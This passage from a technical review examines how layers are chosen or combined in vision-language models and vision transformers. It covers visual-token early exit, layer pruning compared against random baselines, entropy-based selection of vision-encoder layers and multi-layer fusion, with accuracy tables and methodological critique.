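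Early exit, in which the visual tokens skip every layer after a chosen one, worked better. In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, accuracy on general questions was 73.9% when the visual tokens exited after layer 20 and 78.7% when they exited after layer 24, compared with 78.2% without skipping. This fits the attention-blocking experiments, in which most of the image information had reached the question words by the middle layers.

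Hartman and colleagues found that the distances hardly varied between datasets and that roughly the same layers were safe to skip across models. If this holds, a fixed rule, such as dropping visual tokens after 60% of the decoder, might work about as well as measuring each layer. They did not compare their choices with random ones.

### Removing whole layers

Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026) did include a random baseline in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*. They removed 10, 25 or 40% of the decoder layers from two small Qwen3-VL models, always keeping the first and last layers, then briefly fine-tuned the pruned models.

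They ranked layers by the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output, measured separately on mathematical and other prompts, and removed the layers that changed their input least. The alternatives were removing layers with high CKA to the previous layer, using Interlace, a method that keeps the removed layers apart, or removing layers at random.

Each cell below gives average accuracy on the two mathematics tests, then on the five general ones. Both are unweighted averages of the published test scores.

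| Model and share removed | Cosine, maths prompts (%) | CKA (%) | Interlace (%) | Random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 10% | 36.2 / 63.9 | 23.3 / 56.1 | 29.9 / 58.5 | 24.5 / 56.4 |
| 2B, 25% | 12.5 / 56.9 | 6.6 / 45.9 | 5.8 / 45.2 | 5.7 / 49.7 |
| 2B, 40% | 3.8 / 37.9 | 2.3 / 34.0 | 4.6 / 43.7 | 3.2 / 32.2 |
| 4B, 10% | 44.1 / 69.3 | 51.3 / 68.4 | 38.4 / 64.0 | 47.0 / 66.1 |
| 4B, 25% | 20.8 / 67.7 | 17.2 / 51.0 | 17.4 / 54.8 | 16.8 / 52.6 |
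| 4B, 40% | 10.1 / 59.5 | 4.9 / 40.1 | 15.1 / 54.3 | 6.9 / 49.5 |

With the same fine-tuning and no layers removed, the averages are 42.7 and 65.5% for the 2B model and 54.5 and 70.2% for the 4B model. These fine-tuned models are a better baseline than the original models, which Khaki and colleagues use, because the fine-tuning alone cut the 2B model's accuracy on ChartQA, a test of reading charts, from 79.7 to 32.6%.

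Removing layers by CKA was no better overall than removing them at random, scoring higher in only five of the twelve comparisons. CKA was the best method for mathematics when 10% of the 4B model's layers were removed, and the worst on all seven tests at 40%. However, this was a poor test of CKA because Khaki and colleagues averaged thousands of examples into one vector for each of nine types of prompt. Their CKA therefore compares how layers arrange nine instructions, not how they arrange images. With only nine vectors and 2,000 independent dimensions, even unrelated data would score above 0.99.

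Ranking layers by cosine similarity on maths prompts worked better than random removal in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was mathematics at 10% removal in the 4B model, where random removal also beat the cosine rankings based on non-mathematical and mixed prompts. Each setting seems to have had only one random selection. Removing a different few layers could give quite different results, so several random selections would show whether the exception was luck.

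This is the clearest case in which layer measurements helped with a decision, though a simple rule of removing late layers might explain much of the benefit. When Khaki and colleagues removed a small share of the layers, the maths ranking selected mostly late ones, while CKA selected early ones. They did not test removing a block of late layers without measuring anything. When they removed 40% of the layers, spacing out the gaps left by the removed layers mattered more, and Interlace was best in three of the four comparisons.

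### Choosing a layer of the vision encoder

VLMs in the LLaVA family usually take image features from the second-to-last layer of the vision encoder. In *Seeing Before Answering*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested other layers in two such models on seven image and video tasks, without retraining. The default layer was the best choice in only one of the 14 cases. But the best layer improved accuracy by 1.2 points on average, and some of that gain comes from choosing the layer on the same questions used to measure the gain.

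To find good layers without running every task at every layer, Liu and colleagues collect one vector per image or video from about 100 examples and measure how many directions the vectors spread over. They normalise the centred vectors, build the table of their dot products, scale it so that its eigenvalues λⱼ sum to 1, and compute

H = −Σⱼ λⱼ log λⱼ.

This has the same form as attention entropy but applies to variation between images instead of attention within a single image. Like CKA, it uses no labels. It doesn't use the question either, so it would select the same layer for counting cars and for estimating water depth in the same photographs.

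The table compares this ranking with trying the last three layers. The last column shows the result of using the highest-entropy layer instead of the default.

| Model | Best layer among the top three by entropy | Best layer among the last three | Average change from using the top layer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 7 of 7 tasks | 6 of 7 tasks | +1.2 |
| Video-LLaVA | 2 of 7 tasks | 3 of 7 tasks | −1.8 |

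Both rules find the best layer in nine of the 14 cases. For LLaVA-Video, the last layer alone is best on five of the seven tasks. For Video-LLaVA, following the entropy ranking would have lowered accuracy on one task, estimating where a person is looking, from 36.4% to 26.5%.

Liu and colleagues report a strong correlation between entropy and accuracy across layers, at 0.85 for LLaVA-Video on science questions. Since both generally rise with depth, the layer number might also correlate well with accuracy. The connector was also trained on features from the default layer, so an earlier layer may do badly because the connector can't use its features, even if they contain more useful information.

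### Using every layer

A researcher can train a model to combine layers instead of choosing one. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Final Layer*, using nine frozen vision transformers and 20 image-classification datasets. They took two vectors from every layer, the CLS token and the average of the patch tokens, and trained an attention module to weight these vectors before a linear classifier.

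This improved accuracy by an average of 5.54 points over a linear probe on the last layer's CLS token. The other averages in the table come from the published results for each dataset.

| What the classifier reads | How it combines the vectors | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token and average patch, last layer | Attention | 1.8 |
| CLS token and every patch, last layer | Attention | 5.3 |
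| CLS tokens and average patches, all layers | Joined end to end | 3.8 |
| CLS tokens and average patches, all layers | Attention | 5.5 |

Reading every patch of the last layer helped almost as much as reading summaries of all layers. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it helped more, adding 30.3 points compared with 27.3 for the summaries. Much of what the standard probe misses is therefore still in the last layer, but outside its CLS token. Combining layers was more dependable, however. It gave at least a small average gain on all 20 datasets, while reading every patch of the last layer slightly lowered accuracy on three.

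Ciernik and colleagues also tested simple subsets, such as the middle and last layers or four evenly spaced ones. Accuracy generally improved as they added layers, and using all of them with attention gave the highest median gain. The learned weights favoured late layers for ordinary photographs and intermediate layers for satellite images and facial expressions. *Revealing Task-Dependent Layer Relevance via Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion* (Morik, Ciernik and colleagues, 2026) found that intermediate layers often perform well despite having low similarity to the final layer. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) reports that intermediate layers frequently correct the final layer's mistakes, which is a further reason to combine layers instead of looking for the best one.

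All three studies concern image classification, so they do not show how much a VLM's answers would improve. Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen3-VL already combine features from several encoder layers, but their designers fixed which layers to use. Learning layer weights for a VLM would mean training the connector, and probably the decoder, to read the combined features.
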